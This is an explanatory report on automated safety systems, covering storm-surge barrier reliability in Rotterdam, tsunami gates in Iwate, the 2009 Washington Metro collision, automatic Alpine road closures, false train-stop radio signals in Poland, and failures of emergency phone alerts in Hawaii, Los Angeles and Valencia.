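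### The closure of December 2023

On 21 December 2023 the barrier closed automatically at its normal threshold for the first time since it was completed in 1997. The official report on the surge, *Stormvloed tijdens storm Pia van 21 en 22 december 2023* (Zijderveld, Netel and colleagues, 2024), includes an account by the leader of the team on duty.

| Approximate time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 01:00 | BOS pages the operational team |
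| 03:00 | The team is in place on both banks and at the Hartel barrier |
| 12:10 | The port receives an advance warning |
| 16:30 | The port receives a request to stop shipping |
| 18:30 | Signals at the barrier turn red |
| 20:10 | The gates move out |
| 20:40 | The gates begin to sink |
| 21:30 | Both gates are on the bottom |
| 02:00 | The river side is now higher than the sea side |
| 04:00 | The gates are afloat again |
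| 04:30 | The gates are back in their docks |
| 05:00 | Shipping resumes |

The gates moved at the time BOS had planned about seventeen hours earlier. The sea rose to 3.13 metres at Hoek van Holland, on the coast, while the water level in Rotterdam stayed at 2.44 metres. The decision was close, as the national water centre had forecast that morning that Rotterdam would reach exactly 3.00 metres with the barrier open.

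BOS controlled the whole closure. The team was there to step in if BOS broke down or seemed about to make a wrong decision, but did not need to. People at the port authority still had to stop the ships, which the software could not do, and they had two hours before the signals turned red.

The barrier had closed before, first in 2007, but every closure until 2023 was either a test or the result of operators intervening, according to *Digitale innovatie in de waterbouw* (Bakker, Ponsioen and Jonkman). The system was designed to work without people, but it had been running for 26 years before it handled a storm on its own.

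### From one in 1,000 to one in 10

The original design allowed the barrier to fail at most once in 1,000 closures. Mooyaart reports that the builders chose a completely automatic procedure because of this requirement, to avoid human error. CGI says a person makes a wrong decision about once in 1,000 times and calls this scientifically proven, although error rates vary widely with the task, the training and the stress. If the figure is right, one human decision per closure would account for the barrier's entire permitted failure rate, without counting any pump or motor failures.

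Soon after the barrier was finished, experts inside Rijkswaterstaat argued that it did not meet the requirement. The agency ordered a new analysis in 2000. In 2003 the consultancy NRG estimated that the barrier would fail about 1 in 10 times it was needed, a hundred times the failure rate the design allowed.

Mooyaart gives two main reasons for the gap. The first is that the designers had estimated one failure probability for all the software together, whereas NRG estimated one for each task the software performs. Even the lowest probability NRG could assign to a single task was higher than the designers' figure for all the software.

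An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a closure depends on 20 software tasks, each of which fails once in 1,000 closures. If they fail independently, the probability that at least one fails is

$$1 - 0.999^{20} \approx 0.02$$

That is 2%, or twenty times the allowance for the entire barrier, although each task on its own looks very reliable.

The second reason was that the designers had assumed a first-class safety organisation would run the barrier, but Rijkswaterstaat had not set one up. Many estimates of how often parts would fail, and how soon somebody would notice, depended on that assumption. Automation had removed the operator from the decision to close the barrier, but people still had to inspect and repair it.

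By contrast, CGI puts the reliability of BOS above 99.995% per operation, or less than one failure in 20,000. That figure comes from the vendor and covers only the decision computer. The barrier can still fail if the computer decides correctly but the dock door doesn't open.

The barrier undergoes one full test closure a year, which is too few to establish how often it fails. A barrier that failed one time in ten would still have about a one-in-three chance of passing ten annual tests in a row. Showing with 95% confidence that it fails no more than once in 100 closures would take about 300 consecutive closures without a failure, or three centuries of annual tests. Engineers therefore have to estimate its reliability from the failure rates of thousands of parts, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on those rates and the model that combines them.

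### How people came back

After the 2003 analysis, Rijkswaterstaat concluded that it could improve the barrier but could not reach 1 failure in 1,000, so it considered a weaker requirement. A 2006 study found that accepting 1 failure in 100 would mean raising only 6 to 12 kilometres of dikes. The agency adopted the 1 in 100 requirement, which is now the legal limit. This change did not improve the barrier itself, but relied on the dikes for part of the protection it was meant to provide.

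Rijkswaterstaat had to bring people back to meet even the new limit. It drew up formal procedures for staff to repair or work around failures during a closure, and it started to plan maintenance according to risk. If the equipment alone fails in one closure out of ten, a team has to fix nine out of every ten of those failures to bring the overall failure rate down to one in 100. The long lead time makes this conceivable. In December 2023, the team was in place 17 hours before the gates had to move.

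The team can intervene using a panel of buttons, while the computer screens beside it only display information. People can also take local control of individual devices if BESW allows it. These controls let people override the system, but the barrier still closes if nobody does anything.

Official assessments have nonetheless often put the probability of failure above 1 in 100. Rijkswaterstaat responded by adding another way to control the ballast system, the pumps and valves that sink and raise the gates. According to Mooyaart, the agency's own reliability experts still say that the assessment misses important kinds of failure and is too poor to validate.

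### What a failure to close would mean

The consequences of one weak link are unusually large here, and Mooyaart's simplest model shows why. It estimates how many times a year, on average, the sea rises above a height of $h$ metres:

$$F(h) = 10^{-(h-2.1)/0.75}$$

At 3.6 metres, where the dikes are assumed to fail, this gives a yearly probability of 0.01, or once a century. Rotterdam floods if the barrier fails to close when the water reaches that level, so the yearly frequency of such floods is 0.01 multiplied by the probability that the barrier fails to close.

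| Failure on demand | Average time between floods caused by non-closure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (original requirement) | 100,000 years |
| 1 in 100 (present requirement) | 10,000 years |
| 1 in 10 (2003 estimate) | 1,000 years |

In the same model, a surge strong enough to destroy the closed gates comes only once in a million years. Making the gates stronger would therefore protect Rotterdam far less than making them close more reliably. Overall, Mooyaart finds that failure to close accounts for more than 70% of the city's flood frequency. The rest comes from structural collapse and from water that gets past the closed barrier or builds up behind it.

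The requirement may also become too weak as the sea rises. Mooyaart calculates that a rise of 0.25 metres would increase the risk about two- to threefold, which could make it economically worthwhile to require a failure probability ten times lower. That would restore the target of 1 in 1,000, which Rijkswaterstaat gave up as unattainable.

In a thesis, Waasdorp examined whether the official estimate of failure probability leaves anything out, and listed 58 possible events, from hailstorms to a loss of expertise as staff retire. After discarding those that seemed too rare or too hard to quantify, Waasdorp concentrated on three: unknown or underestimated events, ageing parts, and human intervention whose reliability nobody has verified. Waasdorp concluded that accounting for such omissions could raise the estimate about tenfold or roughly halve it.

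The team's training alone accounts for most of that range. Starting from a failure probability of 1%, Waasdorp's scenarios give about 0.4% with highly trained operators and 9% with poorly trained ones. The error rates come from a handbook written for the nuclear industry, and nobody has tested them at the barrier. For the unknown events, Waasdorp relied on experts, who disagreed so widely that some expected these events to lower the risk. Waasdorp treats the thesis's combined figures as illustrations.

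The official model is hard to check. It is a fault tree, a diagram that traces how failures of individual parts combine into a failure to close. Mooyaart reports that it runs to more than 1,200 pages and is difficult, perhaps impossible, to adapt. Analysts account for staff fixing failures only after they have calculated the tree, so its raw result is much worse than the final estimate. This order also hides which problems matter most, because the failure that contributes most to the tree's result may be one that staff can easily fix.

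The dock door software currently contributes most to the barrier's estimated probability of failure. Waasdorp found that the analysts had rated this software with an outdated method, although Rijkswaterstaat already uses a newer one elsewhere. Raising the software's rating by one class lowers the fault tree's raw result by a fifth, so the choice of rating method can change the estimate considerably even if the barrier stays the same.

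Common-cause failure is another weak point, because the ballast system contains many identical pumps and valves. Mooyaart recommends analysing the test records of these parts first, because those records would replace assumptions borrowed from other industries.

### Faults in the software and its documents

The best evidence that the software is reliable comes from the systems around BESW. *Definitief BIT-advies project BEST2DO* (2023), a review by the Dutch government's IT advisory body, Adviescollege ICT-toetsing, examined the control software of the Hartel barrier and of the Maeslant locomobiles. It could trace none of the roughly 2,100 incidents at the two barriers in twelve years to a fault in that software. It advised Rijkswaterstaat to replace the ageing hardware and keep the software unless it proved unreliable.

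This seems to contradict the pessimistic 2003 estimates, but the review did not cover BOS or BESW, and the reviewers received only a small part of the log files. The software may also contain faults that appear only in rare combinations of circumstances, which routine tests seldom produce.

Beers and colleagues looked for faults of that kind in BESW's design. They translated the design document, which contains 15,000 lines of low-level code, into a formal language that lets a computer check every state the model can reach, about 500 trillion in all. They tested 40 properties, such as whether the software correctly detects an open dock door. Thirty-six held immediately, and one of the other four proved fundamentally wrong.

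The work also exposed an error in the design document. If some pumps malfunction, the specified rules can switch on more pumps than the power supply allows. A test with working pumps would not reveal this, and in a storm it could turn a small fault into a larger one. The check was limited because the model used only a selection of water levels and left out some combinations of failed pumps and valves.

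A correct design does not guarantee a correct program either. In an earlier study cited by Beers and colleagues, researchers compared the formal specification with the code for the part of BOS that determines whether the water will be too high, and found some discrepancies.

Waasdorp describes one malfunction that didn't involve software. Maintenance staff had worked on a water pump and nobody tested it afterwards, so the fault wasn't discovered until the pump was needed. Automation makes such errors harder to notice, because operators have few chances to spot a fault in equipment that moves only a few times a year.

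Rijkswaterstaat must replace BESW by 2030, when the system reaches the end of its technical life. The agency's *Marktconsultatiedocument* (2025) adds that BESW no longer meets its reliability requirements. The agency has tried several kinds of contract for a successor, and all failed. It says that it cannot write a complete specification without help from industry, and that very few people have the necessary knowledge. BESW is so hard to maintain that the agency leaves some improvements undone.

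Replacing the software is also risky. The IT reviewers counted 77 questions about how the existing locomobile program works that they could not answer from the documentation. A new program could fail to reproduce undocumented behaviour, and tests based on the same documents would not detect the difference.

### Iwate's tsunami gates

A tsunami from a nearby earthquake leaves much less time to close gates than a North Sea storm. In 2011 the highest waves reached much of Iwate's coast roughly half an hour after the earthquake. Anyone who closes a sea gate by hand has to travel towards the water while everyone else is leaving. Firefighters died doing this in 2011. With an automatic gate, crews don't have to make the journey.

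In Iwate's system, a tsunami warning triggers a closing command that travels by satellite, so it does not depend on cables that the earthquake may have cut. The system repeats the command in case a gate misses the first one. The gates close within about 19 minutes of the earthquake. If the waves arrive after 30 minutes, waiting ten minutes for a person's approval would use up nearly all of the remaining 11.

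Closing a gate can endanger people. Many gates block roads to harbours and beaches, and someone may still be on the seaward side when the command arrives. Sensors detect obstructions in a gate's path, and escape stairs and small doors let people get over or through the closed barrier. But the sensors can also prevent a needed closure, because a gate that stops for an abandoned car may stay open if nobody is there to move the car.

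In 2022 the system closed all 165 gates then in service, and gates closed again in April 2026. The 2022 closure is better evidence about individual gates than any single closure of the Maeslant barrier, because it tested 165 sets of motors and sensors at once. If the gates fail independently, 165 successes suggest with 95% confidence that the chance of a gate failing to close when commanded is below about 2%. But the closure was only one test of the parts the gates share, such as the warning feed and the central command, where a fault could leave every gate open.

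Having many gates also makes the standard harder to meet. If each of the 165 gates failed independently one time in 100, the limit for the Maeslant barrier, all of them would close in only about one tsunami in five. In the other four, water could come in through at least one opening. The damage would usually be more local than a flood in Rotterdam, but the other gates would do little to protect people behind one that stayed open.

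Both systems close without a human operator, but the benefits differ. At Rotterdam, the case for automation depends on the software making fewer mistakes than an operator would, which is hard to prove because the barrier closes so rarely. The case is easier to make in Iwate, because automatic gates would keep fire crews away from the water even if the gates were no more reliable than the crews.

The same difference limits how much people can help when a gate fails. Rotterdam's engineers can stand beside the gates for 17 hours and repair what breaks, and the barrier's official failure estimate assumes they will. If a gate in Iwate sticks, sending someone to free it would expose them to the danger that automation was meant to remove. Its reliability therefore has to come from the equipment and from maintenance before the earthquake, and residents need to evacuate without waiting to learn whether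 the gates have closed.

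## Automatic stopping of trains and closing of roads

A metro's control system slows or stops trains all day, whereas a storm surge barrier may go years without a surge that tests it. Railway engineers have had plenty of practice deciding what equipment should do when it breaks, and they usually design it to stop the trains. Roads are harder to close safely because drivers still have to obey the red light that the software switches on.

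### How a railway makes stopping the default

A railway has to detect its trains before it can keep them apart. Metrorail, the metro of Washington, D.C., divides its track into electrically separate blocks, between 12 and 477 metres long. Each has its own detector, called a track circuit. The federal accident report on a 2009 crash, the NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), explains how it works:

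1. A transmitter at one end of the block sends a coded signal into the rails.
2. If the block is empty, a receiver at the other end picks up the signal and energises a relay, an electrically operated switch. An energised relay means that the block is vacant.
3. When a train enters, its wheels and axles connect the two rails and divert the signal away from the receiver. The relay loses power and drops, which means that the block is occupied.

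A snapped wire or a dead transmitter also cuts off the signal, so the relay drops and the block appears occupied when it is empty. This delays trains, but it does not let one run into another.

The control system uses the list of occupied blocks to calculate a safe speed for each train, and sends it to the train through the rails. If a train receives no speed command, its limit falls to zero and it brakes. This is called automatic train protection. It works even when a person is driving, because the equipment applies the brakes if the driver exceeds the limit.

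Metrorail had two safe defaults. The system treated a block as occupied if its track signal was missing, and a train was meant to stop if it received no speed command. But the system sent speed commands only to blocks it had registered as occupied, so a train it failed to detect would receive none.

### The Washington Metro collision

On 17 June 2009 technicians replaced part of a track circuit near Fort Totten station. They raised the transmitter's power from 30% to 55%, well within its specification, to make the circuit work with the new part. The transmitter also produced an unwanted oscillation, which at the higher power was strong enough to leak through the metal equipment rack into the receiver. This false signal resembled the real coded signal closely enough to energise the relay. When a train's wheels diverted the real signal, the false one kept the relay energised, and the block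 appeared vacant.

The circuit detected almost none of the trains that crossed it in the next five days. None of these trains crashed, because each lost its speed command only briefly before its momentum carried it into the next block, where the equipment worked.

On the afternoon of 22 June, traffic was heavy and train 214 entered the block at about 40 kilometres an hour, below its limit of 72. It lost its speed command and stopped with all six cars inside the faulty block. Train 112, running automatically behind it, had stopped correctly while train 214 was still partly in the previous block. Once train 214 had left that block, the system registered the track ahead as clear and ordered train 112 to accelerate to 89 kilometres an hour. The trains collided 48 seconds later. The operator of train 112 had pressed the emergency brake, but a curve had hidden the stopped train until it was too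 late to stop. Nine people died, including the operator.

Train 214 stopped when it received no speed command, as designed, but it stopped in the one place where the system could not detect it. The system also treats track as occupied when the track signal is missing. That default did not help because the fault supplied a false signal. Railway engineers call this kind of fault a wrong-side failure. A 1980 analysis of how Metrorail trains might collide did not examine faults in the track circuits.

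Other safeguards might have caught the error. The program that calculated speeds used only the current state of the track, so it did not take into account that a train had just disappeared. Separate software in the control centre checked for faulty circuits, but it raised about 8,000 alarms a week, or one every 75 seconds. Around 100 of the network's 3,000 circuits caused most of them. If a train vanished from the display for 30 seconds, the software deleted it without an alarm, because false readings created more than a thousand "ghost trains" a week. The NTSB concluded that the controllers could not have been expected to notice the danger.

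Maintenance staff had a better chance of finding the fault. In 2005 another circuit, near Rosslyn station, had failed to detect trains and almost caused two collisions. Records showed that it had been doing so since at least 1988. Engineers found that such a circuit could pass a test at either end of the block and fail in the middle, so they added a test there. None of the technicians investigators interviewed after the 2009 crash knew about the new test.

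After the crash, tests found the oscillation in both the transmitter and the receiver of 82 circuits, although only eight needed immediate correction. The NTSB recommended removing all modules of that generation. It also asked Metrorail to analyse its track data in real time, so that an alert would be triggered if a train disappeared from the data. This added check would use trains' recent positions, so a single faulty circuit could not disable it.

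### Braking for an earthquake

Track circuits help prevent collisions between trains, but an earthquake can derail a train even when the track ahead is clear. Railways in earthquake zones therefore also use earthquake warnings, separate from the signalling system, to slow or stop trains. BART slows its trains when it receives a warning. On Japan's bullet train lines, the warning cuts the power supply, and the trains brake automatically when they lose power.

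The benefit of a few seconds of warning depends on the train's speed. A train travelling at 100 kilometres an hour and slowing steadily by 1 metre per second every second needs about 28 seconds and 390 metres to stop. With ten seconds of warning, it would slow to 64 kilometres an hour and lose nearly 60% of its kinetic energy, so any derailment would be much less violent.

A bullet train travelling at 270 kilometres an hour would take 75 seconds and 2.8 kilometres to stop at the same rate. After ten seconds of braking, it would still be moving at 234 kilometres an hour and have three-quarters of its original kinetic energy. High-speed lines therefore gain most from sensors near the source of the earthquake, which can give trains more time to brake.

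After an earthquake warning, a train that only slows down can continue to a station, but it may reach a broken section of track first. Stopping avoids that danger but can strand passengers. Either way, the train has to brake before anyone can tell whether the warning is false, as the warnings in Tokyo in 2016 and Nevada in 2025 were.

### Roads that close for avalanches and debris flows

The only road to Zermatt, in the Swiss Alps, lies below two avalanche gullies. For three decades the authorities reduced the danger by dropping explosives from helicopters to release the snow, according to Swissinfo. They then added a radar that detects moving snow even in darkness or fog.

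When the radar detects an avalanche, the software turns five traffic lights red and lowers four barriers without human approval (Meier, 2016). The local authorities receive voice and text messages, check how far the avalanche travelled and look at the road through three webcams. They decide when to reopen the road and, if it is clear, can raise the barriers from a phone within a few minutes.

Meier, who headed the supplier Geopraevent, reports that the system detected 27 avalanches in its first winter without a false alarm. That is encouraging, but if one alarm in ten were false, there would still be about a 6% chance of 27 correct alarms in a row. The figure also excludes avalanches that the radar missed, which an observer could count only with another record of the slope.

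A similar system near Randa, further down the valley, protects both a road and a railway. On 5 February 2019, a few days after it entered service, part of a glacier collapsed and set off a large avalanche. Geopraevent's *Avalanche detection with automatic closure and reopening of road and rail* gives the timing:

| Time after detection | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The radar detects the avalanche |
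| 15 seconds | It enters the alarm zone for the railway |
| 52 seconds | It enters the alarm zone for the road |
| About 2 minutes 30 seconds | The powder cloud reaches the tracks |

A train coming from Visp stopped at the red signal. The software waited until the avalanche entered an alarm zone, which shortened the railway's warning by 15 seconds but allows the line to stay open when an avalanche stops higher up. A zone nearer the tracks would cause fewer needless closures but leave trains less time to brake.

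Debris flows follow a channel, so engineers can put sensors in their path. At Spreitgraben, in the Bernese Oberland, trigger lines hang above the channel and radar gauges measure the height of the flow below (Jacquemart, Tobler and colleagues, 2015, *Advanced Debris-Flow Monitoring and Alarm System at Spreitgraben*). When the sensors detect a debris flow, the system alerts residents and closes the cantonal road. Geophones are a backup because they can still work after debris tears away a trigger line.

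Some systems also reopen the road automatically. The Axenstrasse, a major north–south route in central Switzerland, runs below a slope that sheds rocks. *Rockfall Alarm System with Automatic Road Closure/Reopening and long-term Slope Monitoring* (Wahlen, Meier and Darms, 2020) describes a system that uses radars, seismic sensors and motion sensors to close the road. The warning time is only 20 to 30 seconds. If no rock hits the protective barriers within two minutes, the software turns the traffic lights off and traffic resumes.

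Geoprevent (2020) reports that radar and a seismic sensor detected a larger rockfall at 10:04 p.m. on 5 May 2020, and that rocks struck several of the protective barriers 50 seconds later. The software did not reopen the road, which stayed closed until a geologist had inspected the site in daylight. The closure lasted less than a day.

Under the two-minute rule, no signal from the impact sensors means that the road is safe to open. This is the opposite of a railway track circuit, where no signal means danger. A failed sensor also sends no signal, so the rule depends on the software's check that the sensors are working.

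### Measuring what a closure achieves

For a road closure, Sättele and colleagues calculate the effectiveness $E$, the share of the risk removed, from the probability of detection ($POD$) and the probability that a person complies ($POC$). A closure protects someone only if the system detects the event and the person obeys, so the person's exposure falls to $1 - POD \times POC$ of its former level. If nothing else changes, the effectiveness is

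$$E = POD \times POC$$

Compliance has three parts:

$$POC = POC_0 \times RF_{\text{false}} \times RF_{\text{time}}$$

$POC_0$ is the basic compliance rate. One reduction factor accounts for false alarms, and the other accounts for people who would obey but have too little time. The second factor matters on railways, where a driver may see the signal too late to stop.

Sättele (2015), in *Quantifying the Reliability and Effectiveness of Early Warning Systems for Natural Hazards*, applies the method to the Illgraben, where the alarm stations stand at crossings of the stream bed. The basic compliance rate is 0.95. If $f$ is the share of alarms that are false, the corresponding reduction factor is

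$$RF_{\text{false}} = 1 - 0.66f - 0.34f^2$$

If half of all alarms were false, this factor would be about 0.59, and even a nearly perfect detector would remove only about 55% of the risk.

Sättele then calculated how different sensor thresholds would affect the result. The table shows the most sensitive, the most effective and the least sensitive of the best combinations.

| Setting | Probability of detection | Average time between false alarms | Effectiveness |
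|---|---|---|---|
| Most sensitive | 99.7% | About 1 year | 0.912 |
| Most effective | 99.5% | About 11 years | 0.942 |
| Least sensitive | 99.2% | About 35 years | 0.942 |

The most sensitive setting detects the most debris flows but protects people least, because its extra false alarms make people less likely to comply. The other two settings differ only in the fourth decimal place, so the choice between them hardly matters.

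These figures look more precise than the evidence allows. The sensor data covered 44 debris flows in 883 days, and about two and a half years is too short to observe a false-alarm rate of once in 11 years. Sättele estimated that rate from curves fitted to the recorded signals. The basic compliance rate came from studies of pedestrians and cyclists at ordinary red lights, and the effect of false alarms came from an experiment with students. People at a dry stream bed may behave differently, particularly if they see no debris coming.

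Still, by this calculation, making everyone stop would help more than perfecting the sensors. With perfect sensors and no false alarms, $E$ would rise only from 0.942 to 0.95, because one person in 20 would still ignore the light. If barriers made everyone stop, $E$ would reach 0.995 even with the existing sensors. The remaining risk would fall from 5.8% to 0.5%, provided that the barriers closed in time and did not trap anyone on the wrong side.

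All five sensors at the Illgraben send their alarms through one modem and one mobile network. If either fails, the system's effectiveness drops to zero until somebody repairs it, whereas losing the best single geophone would reduce it only to 0.765. Sättele assumed that a diagnostic program would reveal a fault within a day. Without that assumption, the reliance on a single modem would lower the estimated effectiveness much more.

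### False stop commands in Poland

Railway staff sometimes need to stop every train in an area at once. Polish railways do this with an emergency radio signal called radio-stop, which makes trains that receive it brake automatically. In late August 2023, unauthorized people sent the signal repeatedly.

False signals in West Pomerania delayed more than 20 services in one night, according to Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023). Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023) reports that nearly 100 trains were stopped or delayed that weekend, in at least four regions. Another 25 passenger trains stopped on 29 August. According to TVN24's *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms*, the network operator said that these trains were delayed by seven minutes on average and that passengers had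 not been in danger. Police arrested two men, one of them a police officer, and the internal security agency joined the investigation.

The trains' equipment worked as designed, but the radio system could not check who had sent the stop command. Engineers had made it easy to stop a train because a delayed emergency stop can kill people, while a needless one usually causes a delay of a few minutes. That reasoning holds for accidental stops but fails when someone wants to cause delays, because a command that anyone can send lets outsiders stop trains.

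The remedy is authentication, in which the receiver verifies the sender before acting on a signal. Cyber Daily's *Polish rail network halted by radio attack* reports that the railway had already planned to move to digital cellular radios with authentication and encryption. The weakness would remain until the railway replaced the old radios.

Authentication could also cause operators to miss a real emergency, since a faulty credential could block a genuine command. It also does not prevent stops caused by the control system itself. In *Disturbance Of Trains Movement Under The ERTMS Control System*, Sumiła (2023) investigated why some trains under the European train control system, which uses digital railway radio, started braking for no objective reason.

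### The cost of needless stops

The 25 trains that stopped on 29 August were delayed by about three hours in total. A failure of Poland's electronic traffic control systems in March 2022 was much more disruptive, stopping work at 19 control centres. INTOSAI Journal's *Crisis Management System on Rail Networks in Poland* reports 457 cancelled trains and 1,328 delayed ones, with delays often exceeding two hours. Although no false command caused the failure, it shows how much disruption a safe state can cause when a fault affects most of a network and engineers cannot clear it quickly.

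Long stops can also be dangerous, because passengers who leave a stranded train may step onto electrified track. After the Washington collision, the operator of train 214 asked the control centre to cut the power because passengers were on the ground beside a 750-volt rail. A system that stops trains automatically therefore needs a plan for moving them again or getting people out.

Road closures delay ambulances along with everyone else, and the harm depends on how long the closure lasts. An ambulance that meets a two-minute closure on the Axenstrasse loses at most two minutes, but after the rockfall of May 2020 it would have needed another route. Zermatt has only one access road, so reopening it remotely after a webcam check may reduce delays to emergency care as well as inconvenience. Letting an ambulance through a red light would save time only if the alarm were false, which the driver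 cannot know.

Frequent needless stops can also lead people to turn protection off. Metrorail trains had a mode that disabled automatic protection, for use when faulty equipment made the other modes unusable. The operator of train 214 had repeatedly refused to use automatic driving because he did not trust it to stop at the right place in stations, but he kept speed protection on.

People can also lose the protection of a safeguard that is still switched on, because they miss signs that it is faulty. Before the Washington collision, train operators could see only one symptom, brief losses of speed commands, and none of them reported it. The NTSB concluded that such interruptions were too common for anyone to recognise these as signs of a fault.

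## Emergency alerts sent in error and sent too late

Unlike a road barrier, an emergency alert works only if people receive it, understand it and act on it. In each of the four cases below, a person decided whether to send the alert. Hawaii and Los Angeles County sent alerts to people who were in no danger. Valencia and Kerr County, Texas, sent theirs after floodwater had reached people.

### How an alert reaches a phone

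In the United States, phone alerts pass through IPAWS, a national gateway run by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service's Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026) describes how an alert is sent. An authorised official, such as a weather forecaster or county emergency manager, writes the alert. IPAWS authenticates the sender and passes the message to mobile networks and broadcasters. The mobile networks send it to phones in the target area, even when congestion prevents calls. FEMA does not review or approve the content of the Weather Service's alerts.

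The gateway checks who sent a message but not whether it is true. Checking the sender would have stopped the outsiders who halted Polish trains with false radio signals, but it doesn't stop an authorised sender from issuing a false alert by mistake.

| Step | Earthquake | Flood, fire or attack |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding to alert | Software compares the predicted shaking with a threshold | A person decides |
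| Writing the message | Software fills in prepared text | A person writes it or picks a template |
| Choosing the area | Software calculates it | A person picks it, usually with software |
| Gateway and mobile networks | Automatic | Automatic |
| Cancelling or correcting | Software or staff | A person |

Earthquake alerts have to be sent without human review because they give only seconds of warning. For the same reason, when ShakeAlert, the earthquake warning system for the US West Coast, issued a false alert in December 2025, nobody could stop it before it reached phones.

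A forecaster decides whether to issue a flash flood warning, but the phone alert follows automatically if the forecaster labels the expected damage "considerable" or "catastrophic". Warnings at the lowest level do not go to phones. The forecast office that covers Kerr County gives every flash flood warning one of the higher labels because its area floods so easily. This makes a missed alert less likely, but it also means that every flash flood warning goes to phones, not only those for the worst floods.

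A sender can use a cancellation message to stop the networks from repeating an alert, but has to issue a second alert to correct the first on phones that have already shown it.

### Hawaii, January 2018

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency management agency falsely warned the whole state that a ballistic missile was on its way. A supervisor had started an unannounced drill two minutes earlier, during a shift change, and the script wrongly included the words "This is not a drill", according to MPR News (2018). A preliminary inquiry by the FCC, the US communications regulator, found that the worker who sent the alert had mistaken the drill for a real attack, and rejected the theory that the worker had picked the wrong item from a menu. However, Next TV reports that the FCC was not certain the worker had really believed the attack was real.

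The worker who sent Hawaii's false missile alert made a mistake, and the agency's procedures did not catch the error. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error* quotes the regulator's finding that the agency did not require a second officer to confirm a missile alert. The state's inquiry also blamed "poor computer software design", according to NPSTC's *FCC, Hawaii Issue Reports on False Alert*. The software asked the worker to confirm, but it used the same wording for tests and real alerts. A second officer would probably have helped, but less than a fully independent check would, because both officers might have heard the same misleading script.

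The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* says that the agency corrected its false missile alert on social media after 13 minutes, and on phones and broadcasts after 38. The agency had no plan for correcting a false alarm and no message ready to send. A missile from North Korea would take roughly 20 minutes to reach Hawaii, so people who relied on their phones were still waiting for the correction after a real missile would have hit. A prepared correction that staff could send with one command would have removed most of that delay, without changing who decides whether to send it.

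### Los Angeles County, January 2025

On 9 January 2025, during the Los Angeles wildfires, county officials meant to send an evacuation warning to residents near the Kenneth Fire, in the San Fernando Valley. The warning went out at 3:56 p.m. to the whole county, which has about 10 million people.

This time the operators had coded the right area, but the federal gateway did not save the coordinates, according to an inquiry by Robert Garcia, a member of Congress from Long Beach, summarised in Insurance Journal (2025). The operators used software from a firm called Genasys, in which staff pick zones from a prepared map. Los Angeles County told Congress that its earlier method, drawing areas by hand and moving files between systems, was slow and prone to error. Genasys thought a network disruption might have been why the coordinates were not saved. The software showed the county no warning that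 the area's outline was missing, according to the Long Beach Post.

Without an outline, the alert went to the entire county by default. This has some logic as a fail-safe, because it guarantees that the people in danger get the message. But it also sent an evacuation warning to millions of people who had already lived through two days of fires, and the wording was too vague for them to tell whether it applied to them. The Office of Congressman Robert Garcia (2025) lists that vagueness as a cause of the confusion, along with the software failure and the lack of federal standards.

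County staff sent a correction within 20 minutes, about half the time Hawaii took, but another message meant for the Kenneth Fire area was misdirected the next day. Good Morning America reports that Genasys had emailed the county on 8 January, before the false alert, about "an underlying issue requiring further investigation to resolve", but it is unclear whether this was the same fault. The explanation of the network disruption also comes from Genasys, and Garcia's report describes it only as a belief.

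A fixed rule could have caught this error, but a second officer would not have, because the operators had chosen the right area. Genasys has since added a warning that appears before an alert goes to a whole county. The firm also says that its software cut the time needed to send an evacuation alert from 40 to 60 minutes down to six. If that is right, going back to hand-drawn maps would make false alerts of this kind rarer but would make many alerts late.

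The software could not fix confusion over who was supposed to order an evacuation. An independent review commissioned by Los Angeles County (2025) described the county's rules on evacuation warnings as outdated, unclear and contradictory, and its emergency office as badly understaffed.

### Valencia, October 2024

On 29 October 2024 floods killed 229 people in the Valencia region of Spain. The regional government could send a message to every phone in an area through ES-Alert, but it did not send one until 8:11 p.m. Jorge Suárez, the most senior emergency technician in the control centre, had first suggested a mass message almost three hours earlier. He described the delay to a parliamentary inquiry in March 2026 (Congreso de los Diputados, 2026). Ara's *Salomé Pradas and the Fire Chief stopped the ES-Alert dispatch* gives a similar sequence of events.

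| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 17:15 | Suárez suggests a phone message for people stranded on roofs around Utiel |
| 17:38 | Suárez suggests one again, for towns below the Forata dam, which might collapse |
| 18:00 | The minister in charge, Salomé Pradas, suspends the crisis committee's online meeting |
| 18:38 | Technicians email an agreed text to the control room |
| 18:43 | The river authority emails a warning about the flow in the Poyo ravine |
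| About 19:00 | The online meeting resumes |
| 20:11 | The alert goes to the whole province |
| 20:57 | A second alert tells people to stay at home and move higher |

Suárez said that ES-Alert had no technical fault. The fire chief worried that the first draft would cause a stampede. Other officials wanted to warn the mayors first and called a video meeting, which no mayor managed to join. Pradas doubted whether the law allowed her to tell people to stay indoors. Meanwhile, the technicians had instructions not to send anything without her authorisation. This requirement held up a finished text for 93 minutes.

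Pradas's lawyers dispute part of this. According to Diari València's *Salomé Pradas admits writing Es-Alert notes*, they argue that both texts were settled and authorised by about 7:45 p.m. If so, the last 26 minutes were a delay in carrying out a decision already made.

The criminal investigation is still open. In an early ruling, the investigating judge, Nuria Ruiz, found the alert "markedly late" and its content wrong (La Marea, *La jueza de la dana*, 2025). In March 2026 a higher court found no evidence of a crime and refused to proceed against the former regional president, Carlos Mazón (Spain in English, *Valencia court rejects trial for ex-regional leader over devastating 2024 floods*, 2026). In October Ruiz saw "clear signs" that Pradas and her deputy, Emilio Argüeso, could have prevented deaths in the district of La Torre (RTVE, *La jueza de la dana ve "claros indicios"*, 2026).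 By 12 November she was investigating the failed meeting with the mayors (Marco, *La jueza de la dana investiga la reunión fallida*, 2026), but she declined to investigate the mayors themselves.

The 18:38 text was for the towns below the Forata dam, which held. Most of the victims died in the flood from the Poyo ravine, which the committee had largely overlooked, so approving the text at once would have saved fewer lives than the timeline suggests.

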